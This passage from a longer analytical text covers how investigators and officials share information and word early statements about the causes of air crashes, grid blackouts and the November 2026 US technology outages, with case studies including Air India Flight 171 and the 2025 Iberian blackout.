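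When the evidence lies in another country, investigators also need legal standing to collect it. On 3 November 2015, two weeks before Russia publicly confirmed a bomb as the cause, the head of its Investigative Committee flew to Cairo to meet Egypt's prosecutor general. According to the committee's *Russia's Investigative Committee Chairman on working visit in Egypt* (2015), he wanted his investigators to have the status to document evidence under Russian criminal procedure. He could make that request without knowing the cause, and if he had waited for the laboratory results, they might have been useless in a Russian court.

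After a blackout or a computer intrusion, preserving evidence means copying logs and controller memory before anyone resets the controllers. Engineers restoring power to a hospital should not wait for this, just as rescuers should not leave a passenger trapped to preserve evidence. But the copying is often quick, and operators can practise it in advance.

### Suspicion, notice and a change of lead

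Telling the security services requires much less evidence than putting the police in charge. ICAO teaches the Annex 13 duty to warn the aviation security authorities on suspicion alone with a model procedure for a fictional country, "Coronaland". The investigator has an hour to assess the suspicion, and the chief investigator then has 30 minutes to decide. Drafting, approving and sending a letter are allowed 30 minutes each, so the warning should arrive within three hours. Out of hours, the investigator also telephones the duty officer. If the chief investigator decides that there was no interference, the staff file a note recording the decision, which could later help explain why nobody raised the alarm.

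Under the U.S. Code, if a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional criminal act and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB must, in consultation with that agency, preserve evidence of the suspected crime. At this stage the NTSB still has the legal right to lead the investigation.

The NTSB loses that priority only if the attorney general, after consulting its chairman, notifies it that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The NTSB must then give up priority to the FBI, but may continue its own investigation. The test requires more than suspicion, because someone must be able to point to circumstances, though "may have" keeps it well short of proof. It is also far below the 90 per cent threshold calculated earlier for publicly naming an attack. An attorney general could reasonably transfer the lead at a 40 per cent probability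 of an attack, even though an attack would be less likely than not.

The different standards make sense because a mistaken private warning wastes a few hours of a security officer's time, while a mistaken hand-over changes who controls the wreckage and makes witnesses wonder whether they need a lawyer. People outside the investigation also draw their own conclusions from the hand-over.

The public can infer what investigators suspect from a proposed hand-over to the FBI, even if it never happens, as the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 showed. The Boeing 767 fell into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999 on its way from New York to Cairo, killing all 217 people aboard, and attention soon turned to a co-pilot's words on the cockpit recording. On 15 November the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, said that his agency was considering whether to keep the lead. Dobbyn noted in *EgyptAir Crash May Become Criminal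 Probe* that the lead would change only if the crash resulted from a crime, so anyone following the news could work out what investigators suspected. The next day the White House said it expected the FBI to take over, but officials delayed the change while Egypt sent more experts to help interpret the recording (Simeone, 1999, *Egypt Air Investigation Update*). Egyptian specialists argued that the co-pilot's words were an everyday expression of reliance on God. By 19 November, Hall was saying that the crash "might be the result of a deliberate act", and in the same briefing he complained of "a virtual cyclone of speculation", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Official Suggests Flight 990 Downed by 'Deliberate Act'*. The hand-over never took place, and in January 2000 the NTSB (2000) announced that it had agreed with the Egyptian authorities to study the aircraft's systems further. In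 2002 it found that the co-pilot's control inputs had caused the crash, without saying why he made them, while Egypt blamed a mechanical failure.

Congress wrote the present test into law in November 2000, a year after that crash. Even under the new wording, the public can still draw conclusions from a formal change of lead, so it is usually worth delaying one while the police can do their work without it. The law requires the NTSB to let other agencies take part in its investigations. If a change becomes necessary, whoever announces it can explain that the evidence suggests a possible crime, that nobody has established one, and that the safety investigators are still at work.

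### Reporting a suspected attack on the power grid

American electricity companies must report certain incidents to the Department of Energy on a form called DOE-417. A company has one hour to report a physical attack that causes major interruptions or a cyber event that interrupts its operations, and six hours to report an attack that could affect the reliability of the supply but has not yet done so. For some other damage to major equipment that it suspects was deliberate, it has 24 hours or until the end of the next business day, whichever is later. A final report is due within 72 hours of the incident.

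Several of the deadlines do not depend on the cause. A company must also report within an hour if its entire system shuts down, or if it loses at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes or more in a single incident. It has six hours to report if more than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour. The company can list the cause as unknown on the form. A utility that suspected sabotage after a line tripped, as Guyana's did, could therefore alert the authorities the same morning without making its suspicion public.

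Under the industry's cybersecurity standards, operators of the most important control systems have one hour to notify the industry's information-sharing centre and the federal cybersecurity agency, but the hour begins when they determine that an incident is reportable. A company that would rather not report therefore has a reason to delay that decision. Nobody can delay a megawatt reading in the same way, so a trigger based on the size of the harm is more reliable than one based on a judgement about its cause. However, it also produces more reports of storms and broken equipment for government analysts to sort through.

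The Department of Energy also publishes a list of the reported events, so a company that ticks "physical attack" should expect reporters to find out eventually. That is a good reason to tick "unknown" when the cause is unknown, but not to tick a vaguer box for a known attack.

### How precautions go wrong

Investigators often fail to share their findings with each other. On 14 December 2015, four weeks after Bortnikov described the explosive traces on television, the Egyptian investigator in charge of the Metrojet inquiry, Ayman El Mokaddem, announced that his preliminary report was finished. He said his committee had so far received no information indicating unlawful interference, according to Russian Aviation's *Egypt's Report Finds No Terror Attack in A321 Crash* (2015). In November, Egyptian officials had promised to consider the Russian analysis once they had formally received it. Outsiders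 can't tell whether Russia had failed to deliver the results in a form Egypt would accept or Egypt had them and chose not to count them. A dated receipt for each transfer would have settled the question.

A legal duty to share information is not enough by itself. American law already required agencies to exchange appropriate information about an accident in a timely manner when the FBI withheld the ATF's report about Flight 800. The European regulation goes further by requiring countries to make arrangements in advance between safety investigators, judicial authorities and others. These must cover access to the site, the exchange of information, regular briefings on each inquiry's progress and ways to resolve conflicts. Officials will probably work together better after a disaster if they have already met and agreed on these points.

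Governments may also take a precaution as an accusation. Egypt's foreign minister, Sameh Shoukry, called the British announcement "premature and unwarranted", according to Trip Reporter's *Britain suspending flights to Sharm el-Sheikh after bomb scare* (2015). He had a point about the wording. Hammond did not name a cause, but he said publicly that a bomb was a serious possibility before Egypt's investigators had reported anything. Hammond may not have had much choice, since stopping flights from a single airport shows where the suspicion lies, and stranded travellers wanted a reason. He could still have said only that British flights would resume when inspectors were satisfied with the baggage checks. David Cameron telephoned Vladimir Putin to explain the suspension as a precaution, but Downing Street's *PM call with President Putin* (2015) dates the call to 5 November, the day after the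 announcement, when he could easily have called before it.

Under European law, safety investigators may recommend urgent preventive action at any stage, and a recommendation never creates a presumption of blame. Governments could add a similar statement to travel warnings. It would not convince everybody, but it would give the other country a dignified way to cooperate.

A lead agency may also look only for the kind of cause it knows how to find. El Mokaddem said that his committee would continue its technical investigation because it had received no evidence of interference. A team that waits for others to bring it evidence of a crime can keep searching for technical faults for a long time. The FBI made the opposite mistake over Flight 800, when it kept looking for a criminal long after its own metallurgist had found no sign of a bomb. Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, said in February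 2016 that terrorists had brought down the Metrojet aircraft. But in June 2026 Igor Trunov, a lawyer for the victims' families, said that Egypt had still not officially recognised an attack, and that this was holding up the Russian criminal inquiry, now extended to November 2026. He suspected that Egypt feared having to pay compensation, according to РАПСИ's *Расследование катастрофы А321 над Синаем продлили на полгода* (2026). He is hardly neutral, since his clients stand to receive that compensation, but the motive is plausible.

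ICAO advises that the safety investigation continue alongside any judicial one and end in its own final report, even when investigators suspect sabotage. Police alone may struggle to learn how a bomb got past an airport's checks. At the press conference on 17 November, Egypt's interior minister promised to punish the culprits if a security lapse was to blame. After that, a baggage screener who had waved a suitcase through would have had good reason to keep quiet.

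## Who may speak and what may be released during an investigation

After an American air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) announces what investigators have found, and the companies helping it agree not to discuss the findings publicly. The NTSB needs their help because the people who know most about a wrecked aircraft are usually those who built, flew or maintained it. But they all have something to lose if they are blamed, so the NTSB doesn't want them offering competing explanations.

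### Access in return for silence

The NTSB brings outside organisations into an investigation as "parties". The FAA is always a party to an aviation investigation by law, and the NTSB chooses the others, typically the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the unions. Their specialists join working groups on subjects such as engines or maintenance records, each under an NTSB chair. They help collect facts, but only the NTSB analyses them and decides the probable cause. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* explains that the teams meet every evening at the site, and that journalists, lawyers and the parties' own press officers may not attend.

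In return, the parties give up the right to talk about the investigation. The regulation, 49 CFR 831.13 (reproduced on FindLaw), requires them to pass whatever they learn to the NTSB promptly and forbids them to release it before the NTSB does. This covers photographs, interview statements, recorder data and news of the investigation's progress. At the scene, a member of the NTSB's board speaks for the investigation and gives out only facts. Parties may not comment on those facts even after they are announced. An airline needs permission from the NTSB's investigator in charge to write to its own staff or customers about the investigation.

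The regulation makes an exception for safety. A company may share information internally with people who need it to deal with a hazard, and it may make a repair or change a procedure if it tells the investigator in charge first. Without this exception, a manufacturer that learned of a cracked part would have to disobey the NTSB to protect its customers.

The NTSB's rule of thumb for press officers is that a company can usually say after an accident whatever it could have said the day before. An airline may give the date of the aircraft's last major inspection, but may not say that the aircraft had no maintenance issues relevant to the accident, because that is a judgement. A manufacturer may say how many of its aircraft are in service, but not that its equipment played no part in the accident.

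The NTSB seldom has to take anything back because it releases only facts, such as inspection dates, that stay the same whatever the cause turns out to be. It uses a single speaker to reduce "spin" and to stop one party from offending another and provoking a reply. If an airline hinted that an engine was faulty, the engine maker would soon hint that the pilots were to blame. The public would hear two self-interested accounts, and engineers from the two companies would find it harder to work together.

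### What Boeing lost by talking

Minutes after an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off. Nobody died. On 25 June, at a briefing for reporters at Boeing's factory, an executive said missing paperwork had allowed the aircraft to be delivered without the bolts that should have held the panel. Two days later the NTSB sanctioned the company for releasing non-public information and speculating about the cause. It also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the worker responsible.

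Boeing remained a party to the investigation, but it lost access to investigative information and the right to question other participants at a public hearing in August. The NTSB said it would subpoena any records it needed and give the Justice Department details of what Boeing had released. Boeing apologised and said it had meant to accept responsibility for the accident.

That may well have been true, but the NTSB could hardly make an exception, because every company would then decide for itself which disclosures were honest enough. The briefing's explanation was also narrower than the investigation's. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

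The NTSB can punish only organisations that have joined an investigation. On the day after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, President Trump suggested that diversity hiring might have been to blame, and the NTSB had no rule that could stop him. It also cannot stop anonymous sources from talking to newspapers unless it discovers that they work for a party to the investigation.

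### Reports at 30 days and 12 months

Annex 13's deadlines for the preliminary and final reports limit how long investigators can stay silent. If they miss the 12-month target for the final report, they should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, as James (2026) notes in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*.

A preliminary report typically covers the aircraft, the crew's experience, the weather, the wreckage and whatever investigators have read from the recorders, but leaves out their analysis. In its preliminary report on the Alaska Airlines panel, the NTSB said that four bolts had been missing before the flight and published a factory photograph that showed the gaps. It did not say who had failed to refit the bolts or give a probable cause. The finding was very damaging to Boeing, but its meaning was clear without speculation.

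The public often hears the least in the last months of an investigation. Under Annex 13, investigators send their draft final report to the other countries involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. Nobody may publish the draft in the meantime.

### The fuel switches on Air India Flight 171

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed into a medical college hostel in Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, less than a minute after take-off. It killed 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published its preliminary report on 12 July, 30 days later.

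India's AAIB stated in its *Preliminary Report* (2025) that the aircraft took off at 08:08:39 UTC and reached its top speed of 180 knots three seconds later. Immediately after that, the two engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, and both engines lost power. The investigators summarised one exchange from the cockpit recording, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other replied that he had not. They did not say which pilot had asked, exactly when, or in what words. Both switches were back at "run" within about 15 seconds, but the aircraft was too low for the engines to recover in time.

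The investigators also described a possible mechanical explanation. In 2018 the FAA had warned airlines that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged, and the 787 has switches of a similar design. The FAA suggested inspections but did not consider the problem unsafe enough to order them, and Air India had not carried them out. The airline had replaced the module containing the switches in 2019 and 2023, but for reasons unrelated to the switches.

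Many readers concluded that a pilot had shut down the engines on purpose, though the investigators had not said so. A pilot has to lift each switch over a stop to move it, so an accidental knock is unlikely to move one, let alone two within a second. One pilot was surprised to find the fuel off, so these readers inferred that the other had cut it. They suspected the captain because the co-pilot was flying and the captain's hands were free. Within a week *The Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with American officials' early assessment, reported that the evidence pointed to the captain. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called such reports premature and speculative.

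Each step leaves room for doubt. A flight recorder stores an electrical signal of a switch's position and doesn't show who or what moved it, so investigators first have to establish whether the signal was right and what caused it. The pilot who asked the question might also have been mistaken about what the other had done. Even if one of the pilots did move the switches, he may not have meant to stop the engines. In 1987 the captain of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 shut down both engines by mistake soon after leaving Los Angeles, while reaching for other engine controls, and restarted them about 600 feet above the Pacific. A pilot who had made a mistake like that might sincerely deny it.

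Inferring intention therefore went well beyond the facts in the report. At the end of July an Indian member of parliament asked what the government was doing about the "premature attribution of pilot error" in it. The minister answered that the report rested on the available factual information and contained no conclusion, according to the Indian Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Report of AAIB* (2025). The UK AAIB's *AAIB Update* likewise described it as a summary of the facts uncovered so far. The minister was right about the text, but people had tended to read it as attributing pilot error.

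### What the public heard in the next 16 months

The bureau said very little about the cause after July 2025, and others offered explanations. In February 2026 the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* reported that investigators were preparing to conclude that a pilot had cut off the fuel deliberately. The bureau called such reports incorrect and speculative and said that it had not reached a conclusion. To refute the claim with evidence, officials would have had to release some of that evidence.

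In May, Outlook Business reported, citing Reuters, that investigators were preparing an interim report that would be fuller than the 15-page preliminary one and would examine possible causes (*One year but no final answer*, 2026). India's main pilots' federation urged the government not to allow any interim report (Lalitha, *Pilot body writes to DGCA, PMO objecting to possible interim report*, 2026). The bureau's statement on 12 June, the first anniversary of the crash, gave no cause. It said that the preliminary report had presented only facts and had never been meant to assign blame, and it warned against premature conclusions (Deccan Chronicle, *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe*, 2026).

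New information came out instead through the courts and parliament. The captain's father and the pilots' federation had asked the Supreme Court for an independent inquiry led by a retired judge. In July the government told the court that the investigation had included a "psychological autopsy", a study of a dead person's state of mind based on records and interviews. It did not say who was studied, as The Express Tribune pointed out in *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). Investigators might routinely study both pilots this way, but people who already suspected the captain could treat the filing as confirmation.

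Later that month a minister told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism of the fuel switches, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). They were still examining the rest of the thrust control module, which contains the switches, at the manufacturer's plant in Seattle, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *Air India Crash* (2026). This result makes a failed lock less likely and the other explanations somewhat more likely, but it doesn't help decide between a slip and a deliberate act. The part had also been through a fire, which may limit what a test can show.

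The final report had not been released by 5 December 2026. The government had expected a draft by the first week of October and planned to give it to the Supreme Court in a sealed cover (Mohanty, 2026, *Final Ahmedabad crash probe report to be submitted in October*). In mid-November the solicitor general told the judges that the investigation was at its "fag end" and asked for another two to three weeks, and they agreed (Roy, *Air India crash probe nearing completion*). He said the delay was not deliberate and that investigators had to follow international procedures. The 60 days that other countries have to comment on a draft would account for a delay of about this length, but he did not give that as the reason.

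### Too much or too little?

Critics have faulted the preliminary report for revealing both too much and too little. The pilots argue that an unattributed paraphrase was enough to make the public suspect a dead man who could not answer. The petitioners in the Supreme Court complained that the report focused on the pilots' actions without conclusive evidence. Annex 13 does not require investigators to put anything from a cockpit recording into a preliminary report, so the bureau could have left the exchange out.

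The Foundation for Aviation Safety, an American group, thinks the bureau has released too little. *US Aviation Safety Group Accuses AAIB Of Withholding Critical Data* (Gajara, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the group accused the bureau of withholding maintenance records and flight data. The bureau replied that its team was examining documents the group had sent through a British expert. *International aviation watchdog highly critical of AAIB* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the group also accused the bureau of systematic obfuscation and of failing to meet international standards. The group has no access to the investigation, so it can't know whether the missing records would point to a fault. But outside engineers can't test suspicions about a pilot or an electrical fault without the data.

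The bureau was right to publish what it knew about the switches, because airlines around the world fly the 787 and would need to know if its fuel switches could move by themselves. Two days after the report, India's aviation regulator ordered airlines to inspect the switches on several Boeing models. Air India soon reported finding no problems with the locks. The inspection was cheap and worth doing whatever had caused the crash.

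The bureau made a mistake in publishing the cockpit exchange, at least in the form it chose. Readers learned from a single paraphrased question and answer that one pilot blamed the other, but not the details they needed to judge the exchange, such as who spoke and whether it came before or after anyone touched the switches again. The bureau should have either waited for a verified transcript or published those details too. Publishing the partial version did not prevent a leak that identified the speakers, though if the bureau had left the exchange out, it would probably still have leaked, and the bureau would then have been accused of hiding it.

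Limiting officials to facts prevents them from stating a cause, but they can still choose facts that suggest one. Accurate information can mislead as badly as a false claim, as the explosive traces on Flight 800 did.

### Speaking early and staying silent

Investigators have good reasons to hold information back. Pilots accept cockpit recording partly because the law restricts who may hear it, and they would have reason to object if newspapers could print a dead colleague's last words within weeks. According to Yadav's *Air India crash report likely in Oct*, in July 2026 the bureau opposed giving the petitioners access to the Air India recordings and argued that the law gave it sole authority to investigate. Early facts may also change, and investigators who have publicly emphasised one possibility may be slower to give it up.

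Early disclosure has worked well when the evidence was much stronger. On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings airliner hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Two days later a French prosecutor announced that the co-pilot had locked the captain out and deliberately put the aircraft into a descent. The cockpit voice recording included the captain trying to break down the door and the co-pilot breathing normally, and aircraft data showed that somebody had set the autopilot to descend almost to sea level. Within days many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times. The safety investigators later confirmed the prosecutor's account.

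The Germanwings evidence showed who was alone at the controls and what he did over about ten minutes. Nothing the Indian bureau has published is nearly as conclusive. The Germanwings case supports naming a deliberate act early when a recording leaves almost no innocent explanation, but not publishing fragments that leave several.

Silence also does harm, and the harm grows with time. It is hard to prove that the bureau's silence caused the speculation about Flight 171, because the first leak came only days after the bureau's most informative release. More disclosure would not have stopped anonymous officials from talking, but it would have given the public information to check their claims against and the bureau a better reply than a denial.

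The criticism may also have made the investigators more cautious. A source quoted in Lalitha's *Final report on Ahmedabad plane crash will be ready* (2026) blamed the delay on the heavy criticism of the preliminary report. If so, one badly chosen paragraph in July 2025 helped keep the public waiting more than a year for an explanation. By September the pilots' federation believed the government was planning an independent review of the draft and was asking to take part, according to ProKerala's *Pilots' body seeks role in review of Air India AI171 crash report* (2026).

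The NTSB limits what others may say, but it publishes a good deal itself. It holds briefings at the scene and later releases transcripts and its specialists' factual reports, often months before it decides on a cause. When it opened its hearing on the Alaska Airlines panel, seven months after the accident, it released thousands of pages of interviews and records. The Indian bureau could similarly have published the method, result and remaining questions of the switch test when the work was finished, but the public learned the result from a minister's answer in parliament.

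### What the rules take for granted

Rules that let only one agency speak officially depend on people trusting that agency. The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation and the FAA, so it can criticise both. India's bureau belongs to the Ministry of Civil Aviation, which also oversees the airline regulator, and three of the regulator's officers helped at the crash site. If the investigators concluded that the regulator should have made the 2018 inspections compulsory, they would be criticising colleagues. These ties make the bureau's silence harder to interpret than the NTSB's would be, though they don't show that the bureau is biased.

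The rules also assume that investigators control the evidence. The bureau reached Ahmedabad on the day of the crash, took charge of the site and recovered both flight recorders within four days. One was too badly damaged to provide data, and the bureau could decide when to release the data from the other. After a blackout, every utility has its own logs, which is partly why the Spanish government and the grid operator could each publish an account of the Iberian blackout of April 2025. An agency can't keep such companies quiet by withholding records they already have.

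Even in aviation, the NTSB may lose control of what information is released if the FBI takes over as lead investigator, because prosecutors have their own reasons to speak or stay silent.

The threat of exclusion works only on companies that value being inside the investigation. Boeing did, because it regularly takes part in NTSB investigations and wants to learn about faults in its aircraft before anyone else. Tesla chose differently in 2018, after one of its cars crashed in California with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, killing the driver. The company published data suggesting that the driver had ignored warnings. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation, though Tesla said it had withdrawn so that it could release information. The NTSB could still demand Tesla's records, but it had no way left to stop the company from speaking publicly. It finished the investigation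 and in 2020 criticised both the driver's distraction and the design of Autopilot.

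## Wording the first statement and correcting it later

An official who leaves the cause open still has to choose the wording. "We do not know what caused this", "there is no evidence of an attack" and "we have ruled out an attack" sound about equally careful on the evening news, but each needs more evidence than the one before. Officials who say on the first evening that they have ruled out an attack usually have grounds to say only that they do not know the cause.

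### From "we do not know" to "confirmed"

The wordings below run from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Wording | What the speaker needs first |
|---|---|
| "We do not know" | Real ignorance, which an army that has just fired a missile does not have |
| "No evidence so far of an attack" | A search that would probably have found signs of one, and a description of what it covered |
| "Likely an attack" or "likely an accident" | Evidence that fits one cause much better than its rivals, and a rough probability |
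| "We have ruled out an attack" | Evidence that could hardly exist after an attack, covering every route an attacker might have used |
| "Confirmed" | Direct evidence of the cause that explains the main facts and has survived a check by a second team |

Officials often claim too early to have ruled out an attack because they forget how many ways it could have been carried out. A grid operator that has examined its own control room can rule out an intruder there, but not yet at the power stations that other companies run. Officials can, however, rule out an attack without knowing the real cause. By September 1996 the experts examining TWA Flight 800 agreed that the wreckage showed no damage from a bomb or missile, although nobody had yet found what ignited the fuel.

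The problem with "likely" is that people interpret it as different probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. American intelligence agencies now attach ranges to such words, and "likely" means between 55 and 80 per cent. Under the earlier calculation, officials should be about 90 per cent sure before naming an attack, so an official who can only say "likely" should usually leave the cause open, not least because headlines tend to drop the word.

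### Why "no evidence" can mean nothing

Suppose an attack is 20 per cent likely at the start. If nobody has examined the logs, the lack of evidence for an attack leaves that figure unchanged. If investigators make a search that would turn up signs of four attacks in five and find nothing, the probability drops to about 5 per cent. If they make a hurried search that would catch only three attacks in ten and find nothing, it drops only to about 15 per cent.

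"There is no evidence of X" sounds the same to the public whether or not officials have looked for X. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2003), in *Obvious or Suspected, Here or Elsewhere, Now or Then*, therefore tells officials never to say it unless they have done a study that tests for X. Officials who have done some checking can say what they checked. "We have read the access records for the past week and found no stranger in them" is better than "there is no evidence of a cyberattack", because listeners can tell what was checked and what was not.

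In January 2023 a failure in the database that sends hazard notices to pilots led the FAA to halt departures across the United States. The White House press secretary tweeted that there was "no evidence" of a cyberattack, and President Biden told reporters, "They don't know what the cause is" (Michigan Public, 2023). Both statements were accurate, but Biden's showed how little the press secretary's ruled out. The following week, the FAA said that contract staff had unintentionally deleted files while trying to fix the database, and that it had found no evidence of malicious intent (Schaper, 2023). This second statement was much stronger evidence against an attack because the FAA had by then looked into the failure and found another cause.

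### North America, August 2003

Shortly after four in the afternoon on 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States, the Midwest and Ontario lost power. Less than two years had passed since the attacks of 11 September, and officials in Washington and New York said within hours that they saw no sign of terrorism. That evening President Bush went further and said he was certain it was not a terrorist act.

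Bush was right about the blackout, but neither he nor anyone else could have been certain. Engineers knew that lines and power stations had tripped across a huge area, but not which had gone first. The best reason to doubt an attack was that grids had collapsed by accident many times, while no attacker had ever caused a blackout on anything like that scale. The government had also received no warning, and nobody credible had claimed responsibility. An official could fairly have said "this looks like an accident".

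Other officials did much worse by naming a particular accident. The office of Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, blamed lightning at a power plant in New York State. His defence minister, John McCallum, blamed trouble at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but state authorities there replied that the plant was running normally. New York's governor, George Pataki, said the state's grid operator believed the failure had begun in Ontario. Within a few hours, politicians on each side of the border had wrongly placed the cause on the other side.

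A joint American and Canadian task force published its interim findings in November 2003 and its final report the following April. It traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had lost its control-room alarms to a software fault without noticing, and where high-voltage lines had sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed. A separate group of security specialists looked for an attack. They had reason to, because a computer worm called Blaster was spreading the week of the blackout and someone had claimed responsibility in al-Qaeda's name. After three months of searching, the group reported no evidence that anyone had caused the failure deliberately, in almost the same words officials had used on the first evening.

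As with the story about the Illinois pump, each detail the politicians added made their explanations less likely to be true. McCallum and Chrétien's staff were presumably repeating something they had been told. They could have said "we have heard reports of a problem in Pennsylvania and cannot confirm them", though it would have been better not to mention Pennsylvania.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

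At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within five seconds, roughly 60 per cent of what the country was using. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Juanma Moreno, the president of Andalusia, said that everything pointed to a cyberattack. A message attributed to Portugal's grid operator, blaming a rare atmospheric phenomenon, also spread worldwide, but the operator denied writing it.

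The next day Eduardo Prieto, who ran operations at Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said its preliminary analysis had found no intrusion in its control systems, so it could rule out a cybersecurity incident at its own facilities. The same day, the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said his government was ruling nothing out, and a judge at the national court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage.

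The two men were talking about different things, though many reports treated their statements as contradictory. Prieto was speaking only about his company's control systems, which its engineers had examined, while Sánchez was speaking about the whole system, including many power stations, substations and solar farms owned by other firms. Prieto's statement still went a little far after one day of investigation, since a careful intruder may leave few traces. The makers of Stuxnet, for example, had fed false readings to the control room. "We have found no intrusion in our control systems" would have been safer than "we can rule out".

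Sánchez's wording was right on 29 April but became less appropriate as evidence against a cyberattack accumulated. The government kept every hypothesis open for seven weeks, which let the cyberattack theory persist. It could have reported progress, for instance by saying that investigators had found no sign of an attack in the operator's systems and were now checking the generators'. On 17 June the government reported that it had found security weaknesses but no sign of a cyberattack, and it blamed a rise in voltage that the grid had too little capacity to control. It criticised Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few conventional power stations that day, and Red Eléctrica replied that the stations on duty had not absorbed the excess voltage as the rules required.

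An expert panel convened by the association of European grid operators published its factual findings in October 2025 and its final report in March 2026. The panel blamed a combination of technical failures, including oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected in quick succession. After 11 months, Prieto's statement had held up and Moreno's had not. Sánchez had made no claim that could be proved wrong, which is the main advantage of an open statement but also the reason people get impatient with one.

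### The United States, November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. on Friday 13 November 2026, radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, announced a nationwide ground stop, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Airlines cancelled some 12,000 flights that day (Edwards, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, 2026). As flights restarted, the White House said there was no indication of a "nefarious act", the phrase in the headline of CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026).

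By the next morning Duffy was blaming a faulty router and routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). On the Sunday he was more careful. He thought the router or its installation was responsible, "But we're open", and the FBI was helping with the inquiry (Ma, 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*). That is a good first statement because it gives the leading explanation and admits that it might change.

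Other systems then failed, and ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists them with each organisation's explanation. On Monday 16 November JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug" for delays that reached several large banks, and United Airlines said that a brief technology problem was unrelated to cybersecurity. On Tuesday Apple blamed an internal update, Marriott said its review had found no sign of a cyber cause, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, said that "scheduled routine maintenance" had slowed a classified internal network. Microsoft's email and office software had a global outage the week before.

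Seven failures in little more than a week looked like a campaign. Some of the clustering came from heightened attention, since the Apple problem drew complaints from only a few thousand of its hundreds of millions of users and would hardly have made the news in a quiet month. But the public had no way to separate that effect from a real pattern, and Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, added to the confusion. He told Fox News that "one guy in the tech industry", whom he would not name, believed AI was causing the outages, and that this made sense to him. Mullin was passing on a guess by someone who, as far as anyone knows, had not examined any of the systems. Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, points out that Duffy had maintained that AI was not to blame for the ground stop.

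On the evening of 17 November, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there was "zero evidence" that the outages were connected (CBS News, *Rubio says there's "zero evidence" recent tech outages are related*, 2026). *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said outages, including the NSA's, had been caused by organisations hurrying to install security patches after the discovery of a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The two statements fit together awkwardly, because if a rush to patch lies behind several failures, they share a cause of a kind, even without an attack. Clayton's explanation does not fit the FAA's failure well either, because that followed the replacement of old copper wire with fibre, not a security patch.

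The three officials who testified to a House committee on 18 November worded their conclusions with different degrees of certainty (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026). Clayton said that what the agencies had seen over ten days was not an orchestrated attack by a foreign actor. Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, said there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity in any of the incidents, and that the FBI had been involved from the first day and would keep working to be "120 percent sure". Mullin was "98 percent confident" that America's adversaries had nothing to do with it. The White House issued a press release based on the testimony and Rubio's remarks, *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026), the same day.

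Raia's statement was the best supported, because he said who had looked and for how long. Mullin's figure was more precise, but he had just repeated a stranger's theory on television, so there was little reason to trust it. If officials were 98 per cent sure that each of the seven incidents was not an attack, and their errors were independent, they would be only about 87 per cent sure that none was. They could reasonably say "no attack" about the ground stop, where the FBI and the contractor had access to the router, and "no sign so far" about a bank that had given only a two-word explanation.

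Outside experts mostly found the official account plausible but unproven. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything" and that information was coming out in "dribs and drabs". His complaint was accurate on 24 November. Details about the FAA came out the following week, in competing versions.

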